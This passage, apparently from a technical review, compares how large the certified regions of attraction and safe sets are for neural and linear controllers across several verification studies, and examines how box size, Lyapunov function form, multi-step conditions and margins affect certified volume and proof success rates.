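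They then look for a function h that is also linear in each cell, such that the region where h ≥ 0 is invariant. They require the rate of change of h to be at least −αh, where α is a positive constant. At the edge of the region h is zero, so h cannot fall there and trajectories cannot leave. Because both sides of the inequality are linear within a cell, the inequality holds throughout the cell if it holds at the corners. This turns the search into a linear program. They then use another linear program to look for a function that decreases along trajectories inside the invariant set, which proves convergence.

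The method also tries to enlarge the set. Samanipour and Poonawala prove that a small piece can be added, without losing invariance, wherever the flow crosses the set's edge inwards faster than a chosen threshold. They repeat the search, requiring these edge points to lie inside the new set, and stop when the inward flow becomes slow or after a fixed number of rounds.

Zubov's theorem inspired this stopping rule, since the decrease in Zubov's function shrinks to zero at the boundary of the region of attraction. But slow inward flow doesn't prove that the boundary is near. In the running example with k = 2, the state moves inwards at a speed of 0.05 both at x = 0.95, where the interval covers 95% of the region of attraction, and at x = 0.05, where it covers only 5%.

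For two of their three test plants, Samanipour and Poonawala plot regions that are clearly larger than earlier certified ones. One plant is a path-following vehicle with two state variables and a neural policy trained by Yang and colleagues, and the other is a two-dimensional pendulum with a linear controller. Neither plot includes an independent estimate of the region of attraction. The vehicle result is still evidence of conservatism, because the earlier proof by Yang and colleagues concerned the same policy. If the fitted network is accurate enough, that proof must have missed at least the area that the new one adds.

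For the third plant, a linearised cart-pole with four state variables, the paper reports only the number of cells and the computing time. The partition grew from 183 cells to 45,896, and the calculation took about 70 minutes. A reference region would have taken little computation to find. Inside the search box, the controller's input never exceeds 48.5, which is below the actuator limit of 60. The closed loop is therefore linear throughout the box, and a formula gives its trajectories exactly. Applying that formula to sampled starting states would show which ones stay in the box.

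Bechihi and Kapnopoulos come closer to comparing their estimate with the true region, since they plot their estimate for the van der Pol oscillator over its trajectories. Neither of their two test systems has a controller. They train a neural Lyapunov function on a 50 × 50 grid of states, then use the solver dReal to check that the function decreases in a small square around each grid point that passed. If a square fails, they remove it and every grid point with a higher Lyapunov value. Failures occurred only at the border of the estimate.

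The size of the squares limits how close the certified region can come to the true boundary. The van der Pol region is about 4 units wide and a little over 5 high, and each square is about 0.12 wide. Losing one layer of squares around the edge would remove about a tenth of the area, even with a perfect Lyapunov function. The invariance argument loses slightly more, because it covers only the largest sublevel set that fits inside the verified squares.

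Bechihi and Kapnopoulos's other system has two state variables and fourth-power terms. Any estimate of its region of attraction can be partly checked without simulation, because a trajectory that starts on either axis stays on it and follows dx/dt = −x(1 − x²), where x is the coordinate along that axis. On each axis, the true region therefore consists of exactly the points between −1 and 1. They plot their estimate for this system against estimates from quadratic Lyapunov functions, again without giving a ratio.

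Fitting a certificate to the observed region is an older idea. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) trained a neural Lyapunov function for a simulated inverted pendulum. They simulated states just outside the current certified set, labelled the ones that returned to it, and trained the function to include them. Their proof checked that the function decreased at grid points, with a safety margin based on a Lipschitz constant to cover the space between those points. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos argue that such margins make the conditions conservative and limit how far the method scales.

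### Could a certificate cover the whole region?

Jones and Peet proved in *Converse Lyapunov Functions and Converging Inner Approximations to Maximal Regions of Attraction* that, in theory, certified sets can converge to the true region of attraction for a large class of systems. They construct a function W, similar to Zubov's, that is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction, and look for a polynomial P that is never below W. Wherever P is below 1, W is too, so the set where P < 1 lies inside the region of attraction.

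Sum-of-squares optimisation finds the lowest such P it can for a chosen degree. As the degree rises, P approaches W from above and the missing volume tends to zero, so the gap is not inherent in certification for these systems.

The theorem assumes that the closed-loop equations are polynomial, which the optimisation requires, that the equilibrium attracts nearby states at an exponential rate, and that the region of attraction is bounded. The result concerns convergence without state constraints, so it doesn't directly describe the true safe region.

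The true safe region can be defined exactly in two ways even when disturbances act on the plant. One definition requires every disturbed trajectory to converge to the target, and the other requires the whole set of states that disturbances could produce to converge to it together. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) proves that the two definitions give the same region in discrete time, when trajectories must also respect the constraints. It also proves that this region is open, meaning that it doesn't include its boundary. A closed certified set can therefore never equal the region, but the volume it misses can be arbitrarily small.

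A constructed example shows how coverage and cost change with the degree. Take n independent state variables, each following dx/dt = −x(1 − x²). The region of attraction is the open cube in which every variable lies between −1 and 1. Let V be the sum of the p-th powers of the variables, where p is even. V decreases everywhere in the cube except at the origin, so every sublevel set with a level below 1 is certified. As the level approaches 1, the coverage ratio approaches these values:

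| Degree p | Coverage, 2 dimensions | Coefficients, 2 dimensions | Coverage, 10 dimensions | Coefficients, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% | 6 | 0.25% | 66 |
| 4 | 92.7% | 15 | 11% | 1,001 |
| 6 | 96.4% | 28 | 31% | 8,008 |
| 10 | 98.6% | 66 | 61% | 184,756 |

The coefficient columns give the number of terms in a general polynomial of that degree, all of which an optimiser must handle when the answer isn't known in advance. A polynomial with 66 coefficients can cover 98.6% of the true region in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten, where it can only be a quadratic. No other quadratic would cover more, because a ball is the largest ellipsoid that fits in a cube.

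The low figures result from the shape of V's sublevel sets as well as from dimension. If V were the largest absolute value among the variables, these sets would be cubes, and their coverage would approach 100% in any dimension. Low-degree polynomials fit a cube badly, and nobody knows in advance which shape will suit a new plant.

With a neural policy, the certificate must also tolerate the error of replacing the policy with a polynomial. It can tolerate the least error near the boundary of the region, where W flattens out, and the last few per cent of coverage must come from there. The theorem also does not give the degree at which coverage reaches, say, 90% for a particular plant. Jones and Peet's examples have two and three state variables.

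### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Plant | State variables | Controller | Compared with | Coverage ratio | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Unicycle | 3 | Learned backup policy | Maximal control invariant set on a grid, at 5 m/s | 98.18% | Invariance proved, membership simulated |
| Yun and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | Learned backup policy | Sampled states near the flight path | None | Invariance proved, membership simulated |
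| Ye and colleagues | Car in a lane | 2 | Any admissible input | Proved outer bound on the maximal set | Plot only | Yes, for the network model |
| Ye and colleagues | Agent in a flow | 2 | Any admissible input | Proved outer bound on the maximal set | Plot only | Yes, for the network model |
| Samanipour and Poonawala | Path-following vehicle | 2 | Neural policy | Earlier certified sets | Plot only | Yes, for the fitted network |
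| Samanipour and Poonawala | Pendulum | 2 | Linear | Earlier certified sets | Plot only | Yes, for the fitted network |
| Samanipour and Poonawala | Linearised cart-pole | 4 | Linear | Nothing | None | Yes, for the fitted network |
| Bechihi and Kapnopoulos | Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | None | Diagram of trajectories | Plot only | Yes |
| Bechihi and Kapnopoulos | Fourth-power system | 2 | None | Quadratic Lyapunov estimates | Plot only | Yes |

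These studies cannot show whether coverage falls as the dimension rises, because the only coverage ratio comes from a two-dimensional slice of a plant with three state variables, and the plants with four and ten have no independent reference.

The computation that grids require explains only part of this, since sampling could still estimate the true safe region of a fixed policy. For the quadrotor, Yun and colleagues could run the backup policy well past its two-second limit and count the extra starting states from which the quadrotor stays below the ceiling. This would show how much of the policy's true safe region the time limit excludes.

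Any such ratio would need to be adjusted for dimension before being compared with the unicycle's. Coverage of 98.18% on a two-dimensional slice corresponds to an average width of 99.1% of the reference set's. A ten-dimensional set with the same relative width would cover 91% of the reference volume.

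## Which choices make a certified region smaller than it could be?

A good controller can still have a small certified set. The proof requires choosing a box of states to check, a form for the Lyapunov function V, and how quickly V must fall, and each choice can shrink the set. Several studies have changed one of these choices and measured the certified volume again. Most also retrained the controller, so part of the increase in volume may come from the new controller rather than from a less conservative proof.

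### The box in which the proof is attempted

A set certified inside a box can't be larger than the box. It is usually much smaller, because the standard argument applies only if a whole sublevel set of V fits inside the box.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli measured this effect on a simulated inverted pendulum whose state is its angle in radians and its angular velocity. They trained a neural controller together with V, proved that V decreases in the box where both state variables lie between −12 and 12, and computed the largest sublevel set that the ring argument allows. Then they kept both networks fixed and enlarged the box in small steps, so the verifier had to check only the new ring around the old box each time. They stopped when a ring failed or the box reached ±30.

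With the best form of V tested, the mean certified area over five training runs rose from 132 to 821. The mean and spread of the final box sizes show that four runs reached ±30, where the proof was still succeeding when the experiment ended, and the fifth stopped at ±21. Enlarging the box from ±12 to ±30 multiplies its area by 6.25, and the mean certified area grew 6.2-fold, so the certified set filled roughly a quarter of the box both before and after.

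In the same experiment with a quadratic V, the certified area grew from 60.5 to 378 in four of the five runs. The controller didn't change, so both sets lie inside the same region of attraction. The first set therefore covers at most 60.5/378, or 16%, of that region, a limit that doesn't depend on an estimate of the true region.

The motor can exert 6 newton-metres of torque, about eight times the most that gravity can exert on this pendulum, so it can overpower gravity at any angle. There is therefore no reason in the plant itself to expect the region of attraction to end at 12 or at 30.

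The whole ±12 box can't be invariant, because a pendulum at an angle of 12 radians that is moving outwards at 12 radians per second will be at 12.6 radians one time step later, whatever the motor does. But the states that must leave in one step make up only 1.25% of the box. Most of the remaining three quarters is left uncertified because the sublevel sets fit the box badly or because the proof imposes stricter conditions than it needs.

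The older methods unnecessarily require V to decrease throughout the box, including outside the sublevel set they certify. In the running example with k = 2, V = x² increases whenever |x| is above 1, so the check fails on a box from −1.2 to 1.2, even though every sublevel set with a level below 1 is invariant. Yang and colleagues' condition ignores states above the chosen level, so it would succeed on the same box.

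They tested their condition on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, using networks they trained with Wu and colleagues' code. For both plants, the new condition certified a visibly larger set than the old one with the same controller and V. They plot the sets but don't give their areas. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the old condition didn't work at all, because a gradient search kept finding states in the box where V failed to decrease.

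### Growing the box during training

Li and colleagues avoid fixing the box in advance. Their method has two stages, and the box grows during the first.

Training begins with a small box, such as angles of ±1 and velocities of ±2 for the pendulum. The network for V gives values between 0 and 1, like the function in Zubov's theorem, so the states where V is close to 1 mark the estimated edge of the region of attraction. The first stage then repeats these steps:

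1. Gradient descent moves one batch of sampled states into the estimated region and another batch towards its edge. Training only on states outside could shrink the region towards the equilibrium, and training only on states inside would give no signal to enlarge it.
2. The program adjusts V to fit Zubov's equation and the cost of short simulations, and adjusts the controller to make V fall faster.
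3. From time to time, it simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and keeps those that converge. It stretches the box to include the farthest states they visit, then adds a margin.

The third step matters because a trajectory can swing far out before it settles, which would take it outside a box drawn tightly around the starting states.

In the second stage, the program searches for states in the estimated region where V doesn't decrease and retrains on them. A penalty keeps the level sets from moving much during retraining. The verifier then checks that V decreases between a low and a high level. If it finds a violation, it trims the range of levels to exclude that state and continues, since its earlier checks remain valid.

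By the end of training, the pendulum's box had grown to angles of ±30 and velocities of ±120. Its area of 14,400 was 25 times that of the ±12 box earlier methods used.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) present one of those methods in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. During training, they compute guaranteed worst-case bounds on small pieces of the box and adjust the networks to improve those bounds, which makes the later proof easier. They also set a target for the share of the box that the certified set should fill.

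The table gives mean certified volumes from the comparison by Li and colleagues, next to the volume of the fixed box. Only the last column describes the status of their own result.

| Plant | Fixed box | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 576 | 61 | 70.6 | 487.5 | 2,946.5 | Proved |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 576 | – | 217.3 | 306.3 | 1,169.2 | Proved |
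| Cartpole | 16 | 0.021 | – | 0.93 | 306.1 | Proved |
| Planar quadrotor | about 5,400 | – | 2.33 | 44.5 | 6.64 million | Tested only |

For the pendulum with a strong motor, the fixed box clearly limited the size of the certified region. The region that Shi and colleagues certified already filled 85% of the box, so a perfect proof within the box could have enlarged that region by at most 18%. The new set is five times as large as the whole box.

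For the cartpole, the fixed box explains only part of the lost size. The best earlier set filled 6% of the box, so filling the whole box would have made it about 17 times as large. The new set is 19 times as large as the box, and therefore about 330 times as large as the earlier set. The quadrotor's new region is more than 1,200 times as large as its fixed box, but it has no formal proof.

For the quadrotor, Li and colleagues searched for violations with gradient descent and found none, and all the trajectories they sampled converged. But they could prove invariance only for a smaller sublevel set, where V is at most 0.2. That proof took about 58 hours and doesn't show convergence to the equilibrium. They don't report the smaller set's volume, so their formally proved result can't be compared with the quadrotor volumes that Shi and colleagues report, which are 3.29 for the method of Yang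 and colleagues and 54.39 for their own. The mean of 6.64 million also has a standard deviation of 4.67 million across training runs.

Only the same two kinds of test support the new regions for two other plants with six state variables, a vertical take-off aircraft and a ducted fan.

Each method trained its own controller, but a fixed box sets a maximum certified volume that applies to every controller and every choice of V.

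### The shape of the certificate

Inside a given box, the certified volume depends on how well the sublevel sets of V fit. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several forms of V:

- A quadratic function has ellipses as its sublevel sets. They fixed it in advance and trained only the controller.
- An input-convex network is a neural network whose weights make V convex, so its sublevel sets have no dents. They tried two versions, which add different terms to keep V positive.
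- A Polyak-Łojasiewicz network computes V = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that multiplies the distance between any two states by a factor of at least μ and at most ν.
- An ordinary network has no built-in restriction on its shape. They tried it alone and with an added term that keeps V positive.

With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz form keeps V between ‖x‖²/8 and 2‖x‖². This prevents long, thin sublevel sets, which would touch the box at their tips and leave most of it empty. V is above 18 everywhere outside the ±12 box, because those states are more than 12 from the equilibrium, and it is below 18 within a distance of 3. The certified set therefore contains a disc of radius 3, with an area of 28. An input-convex network has no comparable upper limit on V, so its sublevel sets can be much thinner.

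The second test plant was a vehicle following a circular path at constant speed. Its state consisted of its distance from the path and its heading error. The first box was ±3, and the expansion could continue to ±9. The table gives mean certified areas over five runs.

| Form of V | Pendulum, ±12 box | Pendulum, expanded box | Vehicle, ±3 box | Vehicle, expanded box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz network | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
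| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Input-convex network, absolute-value term | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Input-convex network, squared term | 34 | 212 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Ordinary network, added term | 25 | 112 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

One pendulum run with the squared term failed and counts as zero. Without it, the averages in that row would be 42 and 264.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz network gave the largest areas on the pendulum, more than twice those of the quadratic. It also gave the largest area on the vehicle's original box, filling 38% of it compared with 34% for the quadratic. But after the box was expanded, the quadratic's area was more than twice the network's.

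The reason is that the proof could be extended farther with the quadratic. The vehicle's box grew to between ±5 and ±7 with the quadratic, but only to between ±3 and ±5 with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network. The network was trained only on states in or just beyond the original box, so nothing in training made its values decrease along trajectories farther out, whereas a quadratic keeps the same shape at every scale. The type of function that fits a given box best may therefore be a poor choice if the box will be enlarged.

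This disadvantage didn't appear on the pendulum. Four of the five runs reached the ±30 limit with either form, so the result depended on which form fit better.

Each form of V had its own training runs, so an apparently better fit might reflect a better controller. Only comparisons between boxes in the same row use the same networks.

Yang and colleagues also plot neural and quadratic certificates for the pendulum and the vehicle with weaker actuators, but they do not report the areas of the certified regions. They regard the choice as a trade-off because neural functions can take more shapes but quadratic ones are often easier to train.

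### Decrease at every step

A trajectory can converge even if V rises for a few steps, so requiring V to fall at every step rules out some functions that could prove convergence.

Long and colleagues introduce their alternative with an example that can be solved exactly. The plant is x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), and each step costs x² + u². The controller minimises the sum of all future costs, with the cost k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. A small γ makes later costs matter less, so the controller does too little to bring x back to zero.

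The optimal input is proportional to x, and each step multiplies the state by a constant F. At γ = 1/3, F is exactly 1, so the state never shrinks. F drops to about 0.72 at γ = 0.5 and keeps falling as γ rises. The closed loop therefore converges from every starting state exactly when γ is above 1/3.

A natural candidate for V is the controller's value function, which is the total discounted cost from a given state. If ℓ is the cost of the current step, then V(x(t)) = ℓ + γV(x(t+1)). Rearranging this gives

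V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) = −ℓ/γ + ((1 − γ)/γ)V(x(t)).

The first term makes V fall and the second makes it rise. An earlier theorem that Long and colleagues quote guarantees a fall by using cautious bounds for both terms. In this example the calculation comes down to three steps:

1. Replace ℓ/γ with ℓ, which is smaller, and replace ℓ with x², ignoring the cost of the input.
2. Replace V with 4.236x², its value when there is no discounting, which is larger.
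3. V must then fall if 4.236(1 − γ)/γ is below 1, which means that γ is above 0.809.

The theorem also allows an extra quadratic term in V, but that doesn't improve the result here.

The one-step proof therefore fails for every γ between 1/3 and 0.809, although the closed loop converges. It fails because its bound on the cost of a step is too loose. At γ = 0.5 the true cost is 2.64x², but the proof includes only x² of it. The choice of V is not at fault, since V is a multiple of x² and so falls at every step whenever F is between −1 and 1.

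The relaxed condition compares V now with a weighted average of its values over the next M steps. For two steps it requires

½(σ₁V(x(t+1)) + σ₂V(x(t+2))) < V(x(t)),

where the weights σ₁ and σ₂ add up to at least 2. With weights of 1.54 and 0.46, Long and colleagues report a proof for every γ above 0.623. Longer averages bring the threshold closer to 1/3. As a share of the stable discount factors between 1/3 and 1, the one-step proof covers 29% and the two-step proof covers 57%. These are shares of a range of controllers, not of a region of states.

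They then trained neural controllers for three nonlinear plants with one-step, two-step and three-step conditions, and proved each result with α,β-CROWN. The table gives the certified volumes.

| Plant | Form of V | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Neural network | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Path-following vehicle | Quadratic | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Planar quadrotor | Quadratic | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

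The pendulum's area more than doubled, but the other two volumes grew by about 10%. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, that growth increases the average width by less than 2%. The vehicle's set had less room to grow because the one-step set already filled 61% of its box, compared with 7% for the pendulum. The pendulum was also the only plant with a neural V, so the experiment doesn't show whether the larger gain came from the plant or from the form of V. Verification took longer with more steps because the program had to bound every intermediate state.

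The multi-step sets also don't have to be invariant, so a trajectory can leave the set and come back within M steps. The proof still guarantees convergence and requires all intermediate states to stay in the verified box. If the box lies within the constraints, the set is still part of the true safe region.

The certified set can be made invariant by adding every state that its trajectories visit in the next M − 1 steps. Any trajectory from the original set returns to it within M steps, so it never leaves the larger set. The volume of 76.68 for the two-step pendulum is therefore a lower bound on the volume of an invariant set, although checking whether a state is in the larger set is no longer as simple as testing V(x) ≤ c.

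In the two-step case, a little algebra also turns the relaxed certificate into an ordinary one. For the pendulum, the weights were 0.4 and 1.6, so the condition is 0.2V(x(t+1)) + 0.8V(x(t+2)) < V(x(t)). Adding 0.8V(x(t+1)) to both sides gives

V(x(t+1)) + 0.8V(x(t+2)) < V(x(t)) + 0.8V(x(t+1)).

The function W(x) = V(x) + 0.8V(g(x)) therefore falls at every step that starts in the certified set. Relaxing the condition on V amounts to using W, a more complicated Lyapunov function that includes one step of the closed loop. A more flexible V may provide some of the same gain as extra steps.

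W is at least as large as V, so W's sublevel set fits inside the reported sublevel set of V at the same level. The smaller set is invariant and easy to test, but Long and colleagues don't report its volume.

### Margins and the excluded neighbourhood

Proofs often require more than a decrease in V. Yang et al. and Shi et al. require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step, which guarantees a rate of convergence. This requirement excludes trajectories that converge very slowly at first, as those starting near the edge of the region of attraction can.

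In the running example with k = 2 and V = x², requiring V to fall at a rate of at least κV limits the certified interval to |x| ≤ 2/(2 + κ). The interval extends to |x| = 0.95 for κ = 0.1 and 0.8 for κ = 0.5, although the region of attraction extends to 1 in both cases.

Wu and colleagues instead require V to fall by at least a fixed amount at each step, outside a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. This requirement can exclude states both near the equilibrium and far from it. If V in the running example must fall at a rate of at least 0.02, the condition fails for |x| below 0.1, where V is already small, and for |x| above 0.99, where the state moves slowly.

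A margin for disturbances shrinks the certified region but doesn't necessarily make it conservative. Suppose an unknown push of up to 0.1 acts on the plant in the running example. Close to x = 1, the full input can't overcome both the plant and the push, so a robust proof can certify only the interval from −0.9 to 0.9. That is 90% of the region of attraction without disturbances. If pushes of that size really occur, though, the interval is the whole true safe region and the proof isn't conservative.

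The margin is conservative when it exceeds the real disturbance. If the disturbance never exceeds 0.02, the true safe region extends to 0.98, and the interval up to 0.9 covers 92% of it. In six dimensions, the same proportional loss in every direction would reduce coverage to 60%. None of the certified volumes from the six studies here includes such a margin, because each study assumes that the plant follows its equations exactly.

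The neighbourhood that proofs exclude around the equilibrium takes up little volume, but comparing it with the verified box instead of the certified set can understate its effect. Wu and colleagues exclude states within 0.1 of the equilibrium in every variable. For their cartpole, this is 0.01% of the box but about 8% of the mean certified volume, because the certified set is much smaller than the box.

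Li and colleagues exclude a small sublevel set of V instead of a cube, which lets them prove that trajectories enter the set and never leave. The excluded set takes up less than 0.1% of the certified region for the plants with two and four state variables.

### Which gains come from the proof alone

Two of the comparisons kept the controller fixed, so they are direct evidence of earlier conservatism.

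| Change | Study | Same controller? | Growth in certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box after training | Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Yes | 6.2 times for the pendulum, with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network |
| Decrease required only in the certified set | Yang and colleagues | Yes | Visible in plots, no figure |
| Box that grows during training | Li and colleagues | No | 6 times for the strong-motor pendulum and 330 times for the cartpole |
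| Different form of V | Ledesma Martin and Pauli | No | Up to 5.4 times between forms on the ±12 pendulum box |
| Decrease averaged over three steps | Long and colleagues | No | 1.1 to 2.1 times |

When the controller changes, differences between training runs can also be larger than the effect under study. Three papers report the certified area for the strong-motor pendulum on the ±12 box, using the one-step condition and training approach of Yang and colleagues. Long and colleagues report 42.87, Li and colleagues report an average of 70.6, and Shi and colleagues report 239.04. The largest figure is 5.6 times the smallest, so the doubling that Long and colleagues found using three steps instead of one could partly come from differences between training runs.

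The certified volume varies even more for the planar quadrotor. Long and colleagues report a one-step volume of 103.26, about 31 times the 3.29 that Shi and colleagues report for the original method. Going from one step to three added only 10%.

Simulating a fixed controller avoids this problem, and one quadrotor experiment suggests how large the remaining gap can be. Yang and colleagues trained a controller that receives only distance readings from a lidar and has to estimate the quadrotor's state from them. The proof covers four state variables and the four errors in their estimates, so the box has eight dimensions. Shi and colleagues report a volume of 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ for the certified set, which is about 0.0007% of the box.

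In simulation, the same controller brought the quadrotor to its target height from most of the states in the box. Yang and colleagues don't give a count, but if "most" means at least half, the certified region covers at most about 0.0013% of the region from which the controller works. In eight dimensions, that makes the certified region about a quarter as wide, on average.

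## How often do invariance proofs succeed for learned policies?

When researchers train a policy together with its certificate, 20% to 100% of training runs end in a proof, depending on the method and the plant. Most of these rates are based on only five runs each. Studies of policies already trained by reinforcement learning or imitation mostly describe individual policies, so they offer few rates to compare.

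The percentages also count different things. Some are shares of training runs that end in a proof, while others are shares of sampled states at which an inequality holds. A policy can satisfy the inequality at every sampled state and still have no invariance proof.

### Reinforcement-learning policies verified afterwards

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a value function along with the policy. Since it estimates future cost, it tends to fall as the plant approaches its target. Long and colleagues use it as the starting point for a Lyapunov function. They keep the trained policy fixed and build V from three terms:

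- the size of the difference between the value function at the current state and at the equilibrium
- a correction from a new neural network, which is zero at the equilibrium
- a small multiple of the squared distance from the equilibrium, which keeps V positive everywhere else.

Another network outputs the weights for averaging V over the next M steps. Training adjusts the two new networks so that this average falls below the current value of V by a fixed fraction.

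The averaging matters for their pendulum because its motor can exert only a fifth of gravity's maximum torque. The policy has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up speed, and V can rise during a swing. With M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for policies from three algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC. For a cartpole that must first swing its pole upright, they used M = 20, and the condition held at all 1,000,000 sampled states for the SAC and TD-MPC policies. They left out the PPO policy because it failed to stabilise the cartpole from some starting states.

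Five of the six combinations of algorithm and plant passed the sampled test, but none of the six has a formal proof. By the 3/N rule, the share of states that violate the condition is probably below 0.03% for the pendulum and 0.0003% for the cartpole.

A proof would be much harder than the sampled test. A verifier would have to bound the value function, the two new networks, and 15 or 20 successive steps of the plant and policy, and its bounds usually loosen with each step. It would also need the plant's equations, whereas this method needs only simulated trajectories. Long and colleagues consider formal verification of such policies, with weights that depend on the state, too demanding for existing tools. For their own formal proofs, they trained new policies together with V, fixed the weights in advance, and averaged over at most three steps.

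Trained policies also often settle near the target instead of on it, so Long and colleagues exclude a small ball around it.

Earlier work tried two ways around these difficulties. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhu and colleagues prove safety for a simpler program that imitates the network, and use that program as a fallback while the network runs. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker analyse the network itself in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (2021). They compute an overestimate of the set of states that the closed loop can reach from a given starting set. If the overestimate contains no forbidden state, the policy is safe forever from that starting set.

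### Networks that copy a predictive controller

Proofs can be easier for a network that imitates an expert controller, because a proof may already exist for the expert. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) studies networks that imitate predictive controllers. A predictive controller plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first input of the plan, and then plans again. This can be too slow on a cheap chip, but a small network that imitates it runs quickly.

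Their plant is a power converter with two state variables, a current and a voltage. They designed the expert to respect the constraints even if an error of up to 0.1 disturbs every input. They then trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on 5,000 examples of the expert's choices. The proof has four steps:

1. A mixed-integer program computes the largest difference between the network's input and the expert's over all the states from which the expert can plan. The answer is 0.073.
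2. The closed loop with the network therefore behaves like the expert's closed loop with a disturbance of at most 0.073.
3. The expert tolerates disturbances of up to 0.1, so the network also respects the constraints and brings the state into a small set around the equilibrium.
4. If a suitable linear controller takes over inside that set, the state converges to the equilibrium.

This proof needs no new Lyapunov function. It covers every state from which the robust expert can plan, so the certified set is no smaller than the expert's.

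The same argument doesn't work for an expert with no built-in tolerance, such as the ordinary predictive controller that a second network copied. That network's largest error was 0.24 on an input range from 0 to 1. Schwan and colleagues instead used the cost of the expert's plan as a Lyapunov function and proved that it falls at every step under the network. This guarantees convergence from some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but they describe the part of that neighbourhood they could compute explicitly as very conservative.

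They also trained networks of many sizes to control a double integrator, a system whose input sets an object's acceleration. The proof failed for networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 units. They blame the failures on randomness in training and expect more careful training to fix them. They report only one result per size. Several training runs per size would test this explanation and give a success rate.

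These proofs apply to linear plants, and their computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Sampling doesn't necessarily take less computing time, though. Schwan and colleagues cite an earlier study that needed about 500 hours to show stability with 99% probability for a problem of similar size.

### Policies trained together with their certificate

In joint training, the program can alter the policy when a proof fails. It typically searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions, retrains the policy and the candidate Lyapunov function V on those states, and tries the proof again. The success rate is therefore the share of runs that find some provable policy, not the share of well-behaved policies that a verifier could certify.

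Li and colleagues ran four methods five times each, with different random seeds. The table shows how many runs succeeded on the seven plants for which they report formal proofs. A dash means they had no result for that method and plant.

| Plant | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator with a control input | – | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
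| Double integrator | – | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | – | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Path-following vehicle, wide steering range | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Path-following vehicle, narrow steering range | – | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Cartpole | 5 of 5 | – | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All runs | 15 of 15 | 25 of 30 | 22 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

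Li and colleagues also report 100% for their own method on four larger plants, but those runs passed only empirical tests.

A success rate also means little without the size of the certified set. Shi and colleagues point out that a program could satisfy the Lyapunov conditions trivially by shrinking the set to almost nothing. On the cartpole, Wu and colleagues' method succeeded in every run. Shi and colleagues' method certified only one set, but it was about 44 times as large as the average set certified by Wu and colleagues' method.

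### Counting runs or attempts

Ledesma Martin and Pauli give the clearest definition of success: a run succeeds if the verifier proves the conditions throughout the original training box within 15 minutes. They tested six forms of V on two plants, with five runs for each combination, and 59 of the 60 runs succeeded. The one failure occurred on the pendulum when V was an input-convex network with a squared term, so that combination had an 80% success rate.

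Training from random weights often fails, so each policy network first learns to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a linear controller computed from a simplified model of the plant. The program then trains V for this policy, and then trains the two together. If the verifier finds violations, the program adds them to the training data and trains again.

A run can therefore include many failed proofs before it succeeds. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report the average number of verification attempts, which gives these totals for the successful runs:

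| Form of V | Pendulum, successful runs | Pendulum, attempts | Vehicle, successful runs | Vehicle, attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz network | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Quadratic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Input-convex network, absolute-value term | 5 | 27 | 5 | 17 |
| Input-convex network, squared term | 4 | 21 | 5 | 21 |
| Ordinary network | 5 | 27 | 5 | 27 |
| Ordinary network, added term | 5 | 47 | 5 | 36 |

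The experiment succeeded in 98% of runs, but at most 24% of attempts produced a proof. The 59 successful runs needed 245 attempts, and this count excludes the attempts in the failed run.

On the pendulum, the quadratic and the ordinary network with an added term both succeeded in all five runs, but the quadratic needed fewer attempts. It always succeeded at the first attempt, while the average and spread of the network's attempt counts imply that each of its runs took at least six.

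The success rate per attempt is closer to the rate a verifier would have on a policy that can't be retrained. It still doesn't measure the success rate for ordinary learned policies, because even the first attempt follows training that targets the Lyapunov conditions.

### Policies that pass every simulation but no proof

Li and colleagues also removed parts of their two-stage method to see which ones mattered. The first stage estimates the region of attraction, using sampled states from inside and outside the current estimate, and the second retrains on violations. They applied three tests to the resulting cartpole policies:

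| Training method | Trajectories converge | Gradient search finds no violation | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, with random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of training runs. The results for the planar quadrotor were the same, except that the full method has no formal result.

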